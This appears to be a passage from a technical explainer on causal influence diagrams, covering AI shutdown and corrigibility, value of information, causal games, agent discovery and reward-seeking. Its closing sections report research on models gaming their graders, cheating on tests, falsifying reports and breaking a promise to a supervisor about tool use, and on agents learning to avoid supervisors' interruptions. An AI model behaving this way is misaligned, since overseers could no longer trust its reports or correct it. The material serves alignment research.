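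Carey and Everitt's own proposal is constrained optimisation, which maximises any chosen reward subject to the three conditions. The method works whenever some policy meets all three, but vigilance and caution both refer to the user's true utility. Designers who could specify that utility could have the agent maximise it directly. Carey and Everitt suggest partial substitutes. For example, AI advisers could debate a plan to help the user stay vigilant, and impact measures could help with caution by keeping the agent's effects small or reversible.

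Later papers disagree about what a shutdown design should require. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that benefiting people and being corrigible (open to correction) are logically independent, and offers a design that secures both if the human is reasonably vigilant. Its definition of corrigibility forbids an agent from trying to bring about its own shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops that rule, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe should perhaps encourage people to stop it. Carey and Everitt's conditions also allow an agent to encourage its own shutdown, since a vigilant user may ask for shutdown more often than necessary.

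## Several decisions, several agents, and finding the agents

The agent makes two decisions in the shutdown game, but most of the graphical tests described so far assume only one. When there are several, an incentive at one decision can depend on what the agent does at another. Carey gives the example of a combination lock that opens on 9 and 9. An agent that has set the first dial to 9 has an instrumental control incentive on the second dial, but one that has set the first to 8 does not, because the lock will stay shut whatever it does next.

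A claim about an incentive must therefore specify the policy at the other decisions. In the lock example, the incentive is present under every optimal policy but not under every policy. Carey shows that the single-decision tests can still rule incentives out. We treat the other decisions as ordinary variables and apply the test to the remaining decision. If the test rules out a response, instrumental control or impact incentive at that decision, no policy at the other decisions can create it.

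### What an agent forgets

Suppose a homeowner hides a key under the mat or in a flowerpot in the morning, and looks in one of these places in the evening. Finding the key under the mat is worth 2, finding it in the pot is worth 1, and missing it is worth 0. A homeowner who remembers where they hid the key can plan backwards. The best evening rule is to look where the key is, and given that rule, the best hiding place is the mat.

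An owner who forgets the morning cannot plan this way, because the best place to look depends on the rule for hiding the key. Suppose the owner always hides the key in the pot and looks there. Changing only the hiding place or only the search lowers the result from 1 to 0, so improving one decision at a time will never raise it to 2.

van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, use three small graphs to distinguish the possibilities:

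- **Perfect recall.** The second decision sees the first decision and everything the agent saw when making it.
- **Soluble.** The second decision doesn't see an earlier observation, O₁. But it affects only one utility node, and what it does see makes O₁ irrelevant to that node.
- **Insoluble.** Two decisions affect the same utility, and neither sees the other, as with the forgetful owner.

To define solubility, we add a node Π to each decision, standing for the rule the agent follows there. A diagram is soluble if we can put the decisions in an order such that, for each decision D,

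Π_earlier ⊥ U_D | Pa_D ∪ {D}

In words, once we know D and what the agent sees at D, also knowing the rules for earlier decisions doesn't help us predict the utilities that D affects. The agent can then choose the rule for its last decision first and work backwards. A Markov decision process with known rules is soluble even if the agent remembers nothing, because the current state contains all the information it needs. The corridor robot described earlier can't see its state, so if it also forgot its past moves and observations, its diagram would be insoluble.

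### A complete test for soluble diagrams

The test for useful observations extends the one for single decisions. We delete a nonrequisite information link, check the remaining links again, and continue until every link is requisite. We repeat the check because deleting one link can make another useless, but the order of deletion doesn't affect the result. Nilsson and Lauritzen proved in 2000 that the deleted links are worthless in every model. Van Merwijk and colleagues proved the converse for soluble diagrams, showing that if a link from a chance variable survives, that variable has positive value of information in at least one model.

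Their proof has to ensure that a later decision can't make an earlier one's information unnecessary. Suppose an agent sees the same coin before each of two decisions, and earns 1 if its second decision matches the coin. It doesn't need to see the coin before the first decision, because it can still match the coin with the second.

The proof therefore uses a harder game, which we can picture with two boxes, numbered 0 and 1, that each contain a random bit. At the first decision, the agent opens a box. At the second, it sees the coin, the number of the open box and the bit inside, then names a box and a bit. It earns 1 if the named box contains that bit, and another 1 if the box's number matches the coin. If the agent sees the coin at the first decision, it can open the matching box and always earn 2. If not, it opens the wrong box half the time, and then does best to name the matching box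 and guess its bit. Its expected reward is then 1.75 overall, so seeing the coin at the first decision is worth 0.25.

The theorem does not cover the memory of a past decision. In the example of the key, the test does not remove the link from the morning decision to the evening one, yet remembering the morning decision has no value in any model with that graph. The owner can decide in advance to use the mat both times. Forgetting makes the best policy harder to find, but it still earns 2.

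### Messages between decisions

Remembering a past decision is useful when that decision carries information the agent has since lost. Carey, Lee and Evans (2024) give a minimal case in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*. The agent observes a coin when making its first decision, but observes only that decision when making its second. It earns 1 if the second decision matches the coin. The agent can always earn 1 by copying the coin in its first decision and repeating that choice in its second. If the link between the decisions is removed, it expects to earn 0.5. The diagram is insoluble because the first decision is a message whose meaning depends on the rule that produced it.

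For insoluble diagrams, the strongest test that Carey and colleagues consider comes from Lee and Bareinboim (2020). It can prove some observations and remembered decisions useless, but nobody had shown that it finds all the useless ones. One of its conditions is, roughly, that the rules behind certain decisions give no further information about utility once we know those decisions and their other observations. Carey and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary in the following sense. If every decision can affect utility, every observation is requisite, and the condition fails for every observation in the diagram, then each observation is useful in at least one model. They do not establish whether the test's other conditions are necessary.

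To prove that an observation can be useful, a researcher has to build a model in which the agent can't get the same information by another route. This is hard when there are several decisions, because earlier decisions can pass information to later ones. In one example, a hidden bit is available at an earlier decision, which the agent could use to pass it on. The model prevents this by limiting the earlier decision to one bit, which the agent needs for another purpose. A second route carries a copy of the hidden bit, so the model makes that copy wrong 1 percent of the time. The agent can then expect 10.99 if it observes the hidden bit before its final decision and 10.95 if it doesn't.

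This repair fails when the second route contains two more decisions. The agent can encode the hidden bit in them by making them differ if the bit is 1 and agree if it is 0. At the final decision, the agent compares them and recovers the bit. It now earns the maximum of 11 without observing the bit directly, so the observation is worthless in this model, though it might still be useful in another model of the same graph. Carey and colleagues concluded in July 2024 that a complete test would need new insights. Without a complete test, a modeller can trust a proof that an observation is useless, but an observation might be useless in every model even when the existing test doesn't prove it.

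### Two agents in a job market

In 2003, Koller and Milch extended influence diagrams to several agents. Each decision and utility belongs to one agent, and each agent maximises only its own utilities. An agent's best policy depends on the other agents' policies, so researchers look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing its policy alone. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) gives these diagrams a causal reading, so that they also support interventions and counterfactuals, and calls them "causal games".

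One example is a job market. A worker, who is either hard-working or lazy, decides whether to go to university. A firm sees the worker's education but not their temperament, and decides whether to offer a job. The table gives the payoffs before subtracting the cost of university, which is 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one.

| | Job offer | No offer |
|---|---|---|
| Hard worker | Worker 5, firm 3 | Worker 0, firm −1 |
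| Lazy worker | Worker 5, firm −2 | Worker 0, firm 0 |

Koller and Milch's concept of strategic relevance identifies which other rules matter to a decision. The rule at one decision is relevant to another if changing the first rule can make the best rule at the second no longer best. The graphical test uses the same kind of d-separation as solubility. In the job market, the firm's rule is relevant to the worker because an offer affects the worker's payoff. The worker's rule is relevant to the firm through this path:

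Worker's rule → University ← Temperament → Firm's payoff

The path is open because the firm sees whether the worker went to university. What a degree implies about temperament depends on who chooses to get one, so neither side can settle its rule first. If the firm could see temperament, the path would be blocked, and the firm could hire only hard workers whatever the worker's rule was. Workers would then have no reason to go to university.

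To find an equilibrium of the original game, let q be the probability that an applicant is hard-working, given their education. An offer gives the firm an expected payoff of 3q − 2(1 − q), and a rejection gives it −q. The firm should therefore make an offer if q is above 1/3, and is indifferent if q is 1/3.

Suppose that one worker in five is hard-working. If the firm hired all graduates and nobody else, a lazy worker would gain 5 − 2 = 3 by going to university. Everyone would go, only a fifth of graduates would be hard-working, and the firm would do better to stop hiring them. In one equilibrium, both sides randomise instead:

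- Hard workers always go to university, and lazy workers go half the time. Out of 100 workers, the graduates are 20 hard workers and 40 lazy ones, so q is 1/3 and the firm is indifferent about hiring them.
- The firm offers jobs to 40 percent of graduates and to nobody else. A lazy worker expects 0.4 × 5 − 2 = 0 from university, the same as from staying away, while a hard worker expects 1.

No agent can gain by changing only its own policy. The firm's expected payoff is −0.2, the same as if it rejected everyone, so it gains nothing from seeing degrees. There is also an equilibrium in which nobody goes to university and the firm rejects everyone.

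When other agents can react to an intervention, its effect depends on whether they learn of it before choosing their policies. Suppose the government sends everyone to university. If the firm keeps its equilibrium policy, the average worker gets 0.4 × 5 = 2 from employment, minus an average cost of 1.8, or 0.2 in total. If the firm knows about the scheme in advance, it rejects everyone because a degree no longer indicates temperament, and the average worker gets −1.8. Hammond and colleagues call the first case a post-policy intervention and the second a pre-policy intervention.

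*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) also uses causal games to represent commitment, where an agent gains by fixing its policy before the others choose theirs. In the job market, the firm could commit to hiring 39 percent of graduates and nobody else. Lazy workers would then lose 0.05 by going to university, so only hard workers would go. The firm's expected payoff would rise from −0.2 to about 0.11. The commitment has to be binding, because once all the graduates are hard workers, the firm would prefer to hire every one of them.

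The firm's hiring rule thus influences who goes to university, although the diagram has no path from the job offer to education. Carey warns that such reactions could create incentives that a single-agent test would wrongly rule out, and leaves a full multi-agent analysis to future work. PyCID, an open-source Python library, automates some of this reasoning and includes van Merwijk and colleagues' test. Hammond and colleagues' code for causal games can compute equilibria.

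### Adding a node for every rule

A mechanised graph shows the firm's influence by adding the mechanism nodes described earlier, one for the rule behind each variable, with arrows between them. In the job market, arrows run both ways between the firm's hiring rule and the worker's rule for going to university. Cycles are allowed here because each agent's best rule may depend on the other's. Different solutions of the cycle correspond to different equilibria.

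Other arrows show which facts about the game affect each policy. For example, the proportion of hard workers affects the firm's rule because it affects what a degree implies about a worker. The rule for the firm's payoff has no arrow to the worker's rule, since a worker who knows how the firm hires doesn't also need to know why. Agents can adapt their policies to interventions on a mechanism, which are called pre-policy, but not to interventions on an ordinary variable, which are called post-policy.

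*Discovering Agents* uses these graphs to identify which variables are decisions, instead of leaving this to the modeller. Its central idea is that an agent would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't change shape if the pipe were wider.

The procedure has three steps:

1. Find the arrows. For each pair of variables, including mechanisms, hold everything else fixed, vary one and see whether the other responds.
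2. Test each arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V. Check whether V's mechanism still responds after W loses its effects on other variables, and whether it stops responding after V loses its own effects. If both are true, mark the arrow as "terminal".
3. Label the variables. If the arrow is terminal, V is a decision and W is a utility. Decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect, directly or through others, belong to the same agent.

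In the example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves in the chosen direction only 75 percent of the time and otherwise slides the other way. The cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3.

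If the cheese is instead on the right only 10 percent of the time, the probabilities swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change goes left. It also goes left if the cheese keeps its original odds but the ice makes the mouse slide the wrong way 75 percent of the time. Both the rule for the cheese and the rule for the mouse's position therefore have arrows to the mouse's policy.

The second step separates the goal from the means by removing a variable's effects and checking whether the mouse still adapts. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so position is only a means. Getting the cheese has no further effects to remove, and the mouse still responds to where the cheese is, so getting the cheese is the goal. If the mouse's choice no longer affects its position, the mouse has no reason to respond to anything. The procedure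 therefore labels the choice as a decision and getting the cheese as its utility.

Whether a system counts as an agent can depend on how much of its history the experiment includes. If a heater starts to cool a room instead of warming it, an existing thermostat won't adapt, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known. The thermostat therefore counts as an agent only together with the process that created it. For the same reason, *Discovering Agents* generally counts reinforcement learning with its training process as an agent, but not the fixed policy that training produces.

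The procedure provably finds the correct diagram under strong assumptions. For example, the agents must act optimally in every situation, and the experimenter must be able to change each rule freely in ways the agents can learn about. The procedure also fails in some cases relevant to AI safety. If a person and a robot assistant have the same utility, it merges them into one agent. It can also miss an agent that affects its own utility only through another agent's reaction.

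### When a diagram hides an adaptation

The earlier proposal was to reward a recommender according to a frozen model of its user, so that it gains nothing by changing the user's opinions. Mechanised graphs show that this proposal is ambiguous. *Discovering Agents* points out that designers often build such a model from past clicks.

With the click rates in the earlier table, a model that learned from such records predicts 0.8 for the polarising post, so the recommender shows it. If polarising posts had not stirred users up, the records would show 0.4, and the recommender would show the neutral post, which gets 0.5. The recommender's policy therefore depends on how posts change opinions:

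Rule for influenced opinions → Rule for predicted clicks → Recommender's policy

If the designers obtained the model by a method that doesn't depend on how posts influence people, the first arrow disappears. The ordinary diagram is the same in both cases. *Discovering Agents* concludes that graphical tests for incentives are trustworthy only if the mechanisms of non-decision variables have no incoming arrows. This condition is easy to overlook because an ordinary diagram doesn't show mechanisms.

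### One Q-learner, two diagrams

The same problem affects Carey's Q-learner, described earlier. The learner has an instrumental control incentive on the next state if its utility node is the reward, but not if that node is its own estimate of future reward. Suppose the learner can oil a machine or wait. The machine will run with probability 0.9 if the learner oils it and 0.2 if the learner waits, and the learner gets a reward of 1 if the machine runs.

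The program oils the machine in both diagrams. In the first, its expected reward would fall from 0.9 to 0.2 if it oiled the machine but the next state were the one that would have followed waiting. In the second, however, the estimate for oiling is 0.9 whatever then happens to the machine.

A mechanised graph shows why the second diagram is misleading while the Q-learner is still training. If oil stopped helping the machine, the estimate for oiling would fall with experience, and the Q-learner's behaviour would change. The rule for the next state therefore affects the rule for the estimate, which affects the policy. As with the recommender that learns from clicks, an ordinary variable's mechanism has an incoming arrow, so the absence of an incentive in the diagram is not reliable evidence that there is none.

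*Discovering Agents* applies its procedure to an actor-critic system, a close relative of the Q-learner. The critic estimates the reward of each action, and the actor uses these estimates to choose an action. The procedure finds two agents. The actor's utility is the critic's estimate for the chosen action, and the critic's utility is higher the closer that estimate is to the actual reward. The critic's rule responds directly to changes in how the state works, while the actor's rule responds to them only through the critic's rule. When modelled with fewer variables, the same system appears as a single agent with an instrumental control incentive on the state and the reward.

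The experiments can therefore rule out a diagram that treats a learned estimate as a fixed part of the environment. They do not yet provide an incentive test for the two-agent diagram. Such a test would have to capture the joint influence of the actor and critic. The experiments also do not determine whether to study the system during or after training. After training, the estimate for oiling stays at 0.9 even if oil stops working, so the diagram of an agent that maximises its estimate becomes accurate.

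The labels also depend on which variables the modeller includes. If the graph leaves out the true utility, the procedure may label that utility's causes as utilities, and if it leaves out a decision, the procedure may label the decision's effects as decisions. Carey adds that the labels can also depend on which variables the modeller treats as mechanisms and which as ordinary variables, and that this dependence needs further research.

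## When the diagram is incomplete or the agent is not optimal

The graphical tests assume that the diagram has all the arrows it should and that the agent maximises the utility in the diagram. Real cases rarely meet either condition exactly. How much a wrong arrow matters depends on which arrow it is and which test the modeller uses.

### Missing and needless arrows

The test for an instrumental control incentive looks for a directed path from the decision through a variable X to utility. Adding an arrow to a graph can create such a path but can never break one, because every arrow on the old path is still there. A missing arrow can therefore give false reassurance, while a needless one can only give a false alarm. (This argument comes from the tests themselves, not from a published paper.)

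Suppose a recommender's designers believe that opinions don't affect clicks, so they leave out the arrow from opinions to clicks. The diagram then rules out an incentive to influence opinions. If users actually click at the rates given earlier, the system still gains 0.3 clicks per post by influencing their opinions.

A modeller who wants to rule out an incentive should treat every uncertain arrow as present. Ten such arrows allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 graphs, but the modeller only needs to check the one that contains all ten. If that graph has no path from the decision through X to utility, no other graph does either. If an arrow's direction is unknown, the modeller has to check each direction separately, because drawing both would create a cycle. A backwards arrow omits a real arrow and adds a false one, so it can hide a real incentive or suggest one that doesn't exist.

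Even a weak link can change what an optimal system does. In the earlier example, stirring up the user raised the polarising post's click rate only from 0.5 to 0.501. Most modellers would be tempted to leave out that link, but because of it an optimal system would show every user the polarising post.

Leaving out the diagram doesn't avoid these errors. Everitt and colleagues cite a result by Miller and others that some incentives can be inferred only from a causal model.

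### Information links are an exception

The same reasoning applies to the tests for useful information if the new arrow doesn't lead into the decision, because any path that was open stays open. An arrow into the decision is an information link, which changes what the agent sees. These tests hold everything the agent sees fixed, so a new information link can close a path.

Suppose the agent sees X, which is only a sign of Z, and Z affects utility:

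- Z → X ⋯> Decision
- Z → Utility and Decision → Utility

X is requisite because the path X ← Z → Utility is open, so the diagram admits a response incentive on X. If the agent also sees Z, that blocks the path, X becomes nonrequisite, and the response incentive on X disappears. In the burglary example, where X is the call and Z is the burglar, an owner with a camera that shows any burglar can ignore the phone.

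A new information link can also open a path. The fitness tracker's firmware, for example, was useful only because the system observed the step count. The table shows how an extra arrow can affect each verdict in a diagram with one decision.

| Incentive | Extra arrow that doesn't lead into the decision | Extra information link |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental control | Can only add it | No effect |
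| Impact | Can only add it | No effect |
| Value of information | Can only add it | Can add or remove it |
| Response | Can only add it | Can add or remove it |
| Value of control | Can only add it | Can add or remove it |

(The entry for value of information assumes that the new arrow doesn't make the variable a consequence of the decision, since the definition would then no longer apply.)

Wrongly showing an incentive that the agent doesn't have is the safer error only when that incentive is unwanted. Everitt and colleagues point out that designers want an agent to respond to some things, such as a command to switch off. Suppose a supervisor sends a warehouse robot a stop signal whenever someone is in its way, and the diagram shows that the robot has reason to respond. If the robot also has a reliable camera that the diagram leaves out, it can already detect the person and may have no reason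 to respond to the signal.

### The designer's diagram, the world's and the agent's

An agent can plan to use a causal link only if its model of the world includes that link. This means there are three graphs to consider: the one the designers draw, the true one and the one the agent has learned. If a way to tamper with the reward is missing from both the designers' graph and the agent's, the agent may find it by chance but will not plan to use it. The danger is greater when the agent has learned of a link that the designers don't know about.

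The agent's model depends partly on where its data comes from. Schulte and Poupart (2024) argue in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* that an agent that learns from its own exploration can treat the frequencies it observes as causal effects. The agent has access to the causes of its own actions, so no hidden factor influences both its exploratory actions and its rewards.

An agent that learns from records of someone else's decisions lacks this protection. In one example, a driving program learns from human drivers, who brake partly in response to the tail light of the car in front. The program's data includes the positions and speeds of other cars but not the tail light, which is related to both the human's braking and the risk of an accident, so the program could misjudge the effect of braking. Records of Go games don't have this problem, because both players see the whole board.

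### What an adaptable agent must have learned

If an agent copes well with enough changes to its environment, you can recover a causal model of the environment from the agent's behaviour. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove this in *Robust agents learn causal world models* for causal influence diagrams with one decision and one utility. They consider "local interventions" and random mixtures of them. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable, such as fixing it at one value or swapping yes and no. If the agent has an optimal policy for every mixture, then in almost every model those policies determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that affect utility.

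The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a homeowner expects burglars. The owner has no phone, going home costs 10, and a burglary costs 100 unless the owner goes home. The researcher tells the owner that, with probability q, someone will send a burglar tonight regardless of what would otherwise have happened. If p is the ordinary probability of a burglar, the owner should switch to going home when

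q + (1 − q) × p = 0.1

An owner who switches at q = 1/11, or about 9.1 percent, must be using p = 1 percent.

Behaviour can show which way an arrow points in a similar way. Suppose the owner has a phone again and learns that a prankster will make it ring. An owner who knows that burglars cause calls, and not the reverse, stays at work, while one who has learned only that calls and burglars go together rushes home.

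Richens and Everitt extend the result to nearly optimal agents. An agent's regret is the difference between the best attainable expected utility and the expected utility its policy achieves. For small regrets, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links may be lost. In the burglary example, an owner who tolerates a regret of 0.5 might switch slightly early or late, so the researcher's estimate of p could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.5 percent.

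The assumptions are strong, because the agent must know what has changed and cope with every mixture of changes to any relevant variable. The theorem also excludes decisions that affect utility by changing the environment. This matters for incentives because a recommender that gains clicks by changing opinions makes that kind of decision, so the theorem doesn't show that it must learn how posts affect opinions.

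### Agents that can pursue many goals

A later theorem does cover actions that change the environment. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that can be told to reach a series of sub-goals in order, or to achieve either of two such series. The agent sees the full state of its environment, which is finite, has fixed rules, and allows every state to be reached from every other. On every goal with up to n sub-goals, the agent must succeed at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent, where δ is its failure rate.

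Its policy then determines an estimate of the probability P of each possible next state after each action. The error of that estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

A researcher obtains the estimate by giving the agent choices between incompatible goals and observing which one it pursues. For example, the researcher could ask the agent to oil a machine 100 times and let it choose whether to make the machine run at most k times or more than k times. If oiling works 90 percent of the time, a capable agent switches from the second goal to the first as k rises past about 90.

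The table shows the largest possible error for that 90 percent probability.

| Sub-goals, n | Failure rate, δ | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 10% | 0.14 |
| 101 | 10% | 0.045 |
| 101 | 90% | 0.13 |
| 1,001 | 90% | 0.042 |

Even an agent that usually fails must have learned an accurate model if it meets the bound on long enough goals. In experiments, the error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, and the method recovered accurate models even from agents that strongly violated the theorem's assumptions.

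For rare events, the error can be larger than the probability being estimated. If an outcome has a probability of 0.001, an agent with 101 sub-goals and a failure rate of 10 percent could be wrong by 0.0047, almost five times that probability. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent knows about a way to tamper that seldom works.

The result also doesn't usefully apply to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that when such an agent is optimal, its policy places no meaningful limits on the probabilities. The agent may still contain a model of the world, but its competence doesn't prove that it does.

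### Predicting an agent in new conditions

These theorems assume that a researcher can observe the agent's policy across a very wide range of changes or goals, but before release, designers usually have records from only a few environments. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study how much designers can infer from those records about what the agent will do elsewhere. They assume that the agent acts on its own causal model, which fits the recorded data. Many models may fit, so they calculate the range of expected utilities that each action could have after a change. An agent is "weakly predictable" if at least one action is worse than another under every model that fits.

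Suppose a delivery robot can use a tunnel or a bridge. Records show that on days when a certain gate is open, the tunnel works 90 percent of the time and the bridge 20 percent. We can't predict from these records alone what the robot will do if someone props the gate open every day, because the gate may normally close for a reason that also affects the routes, such as a flood in the tunnel.

If the gate is normally open on 90 percent of days, propping it open gives the tunnel a success rate of at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The bridge can reach at most 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.28, so the robot will choose the tunnel whatever it believes about the other days. But if the gate is normally open on only 30 percent of days, the tunnel's rate could be as low as 0.27 and the bridge's as high as 0.76. A robot that fits the records perfectly could prefer either route.

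If a causal diagram showed that nothing affects both the gate and the routes, the figures of 90 and 20 percent would carry over, and the robot would choose the tunnel in both cases. Bellot and colleagues suggest using such structural knowledge to narrow their bounds. They also suggest allowing for agents that are less competent, don't always choose the best action, or pursue a goal correlated with the intended one. Allowing for less competent agents widens the bounds.

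### Agents that fall short of the optimum

Most incentive definitions describe what every optimal policy does. The behaviour of a nearly optimal agent also depends on the size of the gain. In the original table of click rates, polarising posts get 0.8 and neutral posts 0.5. A recommender that shows polarising posts a fraction s of the time has a regret of 0.3 × (1 − s). If its regret is at most 0.06, it must show them at least 80 percent of the time. If the click rates were instead 0.501 and 0.5, a recommender with the same limit on its regret might never show a polarising post.

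Some conclusions that an incentive is absent are also stronger than others. If no path runs from the decision through X to utility, the agent cannot gain utility through X under any policy. But the absence of a response incentive means only that some optimal policy ignores the variable. A poorly trained agent can still respond to it, as Mr Jones would if he watered his lawn whenever the newspaper arrived.

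### Whether reward becomes the goal

An agent may also be competent at something other than the goal in the diagram. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites Turner (2022) for the point that a model can reliably earn high reward without reasoning about the reward process or having any internal concept of reward. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever produced the rewarded behaviour, which need not include a goal of getting more reward. If an agent never tampered with its reward during training, training never strengthened tampering, even if the diagram shows that tampering would earn the most reward.

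One reply is that the utility node can stand for whatever goal best predicts the trained system's behaviour, as in the intentional stance described earlier. The theory then still applies, but the modeller has to find out what that goal is.

Another reply is that training can make an agent respond to an incentive it has no concept of. A recommender that tries both kinds of post will learn to show the one that gets more clicks, even if it has no internal representation of users' opinions. Turner's objection is therefore strongest for opportunities that the agent never came across in training, such as a way to rewrite its reward function.

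Højmark and colleagues add that a model can succeed in almost any training environment by working out what earns reward, so training may well produce models that do this. They call a model "reward-seeking" to the extent that it represents its grader (the process that scores its outputs) and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

Neither good nor bad behaviour is enough to show whether a model is reward-seeking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking, which means getting high reward through actions the designers didn't intend. The boat that circles for points is hacking its reward, but it isn't reward-seeking because it has no concept of a grader. A model might avoid cheating on a programming test only because it expects a grader to catch it. That model is reward-seeking, though it behaves as intended.

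### The learning algorithm

Two agents with the same diagram can behave differently because they learn in different ways. Everitt and colleagues note that factors other than incentives also shape behaviour, including the learning algorithm, limits on computation and the agent's interface with its environment.

How an agent responds to an incentive can depend on its learning algorithm. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger, Maharaj and Leike studied systems whose outputs change the inputs they receive later, as when a recommender drives some users away. They found that adding meta-learning, an outer process that adjusts the learner itself, could make a system exploit such changes. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021), Langlois and Everitt analysed agents whose supervisors sometimes override their actions. Some algorithms ignored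 the overrides, while others learned to avoid those that reduced reward.

In one example, a robot can take a short route worth 10 or a long one worth 7. On the short route, a supervisor stops it half the time, and it then gets nothing. Q-learning values the short route by the best action available there, which is to continue, so it scores the route at 10 and keeps using it. SARSA values the route by what actually happens next, so it scores the short route at 5 and takes the long one, where no supervisor interrupts it. The long route earns more on average, so the Q-learner stays under supervision because it fails to maximise reward.

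### Testing for reward-seeking

A model that serves its users and one that serves its grader behave alike as long as the two want the same thing. Højmark and colleagues separate them by changing what the model believes. They fine-tune a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, which describe what the grader and some other authority prefer. One copy of the model learns, for instance, that the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and users prefer double ones. A second copy learns the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is how far behaviour shifts towards the grader's preference:

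Rate of single quotes when the grader prefers them − rate when users prefer them

Changing only the model's beliefs about the grader did not work, because a model that wants to please users may follow the grader's preference as a sign of theirs. This is the case described above, with the grader's preference as X and the users' preference as Z. Once the model also learns what users want, it no longer needs the grader's preference as evidence. If it still follows the grader, a desire to please users is a poor explanation of its behaviour.

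To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the authority each version was trained to please. The exception was the version trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The unmodified model had already favoured the grader, so the training may not have been strong enough.

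They then applied the method to four checkpoints (saved stages) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models' tendency to follow the grader over other authorities rose during training. Their preferences between the other authorities changed much less. The rise was clear in two of the four main sets, and results were mixed in the other two.

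In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to complete its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards task completion and leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87 percent of the time before reading the documents, so the documents didn't teach it to be dishonest. Its behavior changed greatly when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

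The method also detected models that others had trained to cheat on tests. For gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, it was 2 points in the original and 15 in the cheating version.

Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found representations of the grader inside Claude Fable 5. When researchers suppressed these representations, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This suggests that Turner's description of a model that earns reward without any concept of it does not fit every current model.

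These results don't show that the models value reward for its own sake. A model might please its grader to avoid modification, and the test would give the same result. The findings also apply only to the tasks tested, and the o3 checkpoints had not had the safety training that a released model receives. Højmark and colleagues couldn't rule out that some feature of the documents themselves favoured one authority.

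### When training favours reward-seeking

The variety of training tasks may affect whether a model becomes reward-seeking. Suppose a model trains for 10,000 episodes, spread evenly over 100 kinds of task. A trick that works for one kind of task can earn reward in only 100 episodes, but working out what the grader rewards can help in all 10,000. If every episode involved the same kind of task, the trick could also help in all 10,000.

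*Physics of RL* explores this idea in a mathematical toy model, in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training is diverse enough. The boundary where reward-seeking starts to dominate is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot of initial probability against diversity, so each tenfold fall in the initial probability requires diversity to rise by a roughly constant factor.

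Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) develops a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers want to identify the pressures that make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can address the root cause. They tested the framework on several training setups.

Reinforcement learning does not always increase reward-seeking. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the o3 experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks, and found no such increase. The results for o3 and Olmo 3 might differ because of the variety of their training, but also because of the models' size or the length of their training. To separate these explanations, researchers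 would need training runs that differ only in the variety of their tasks.
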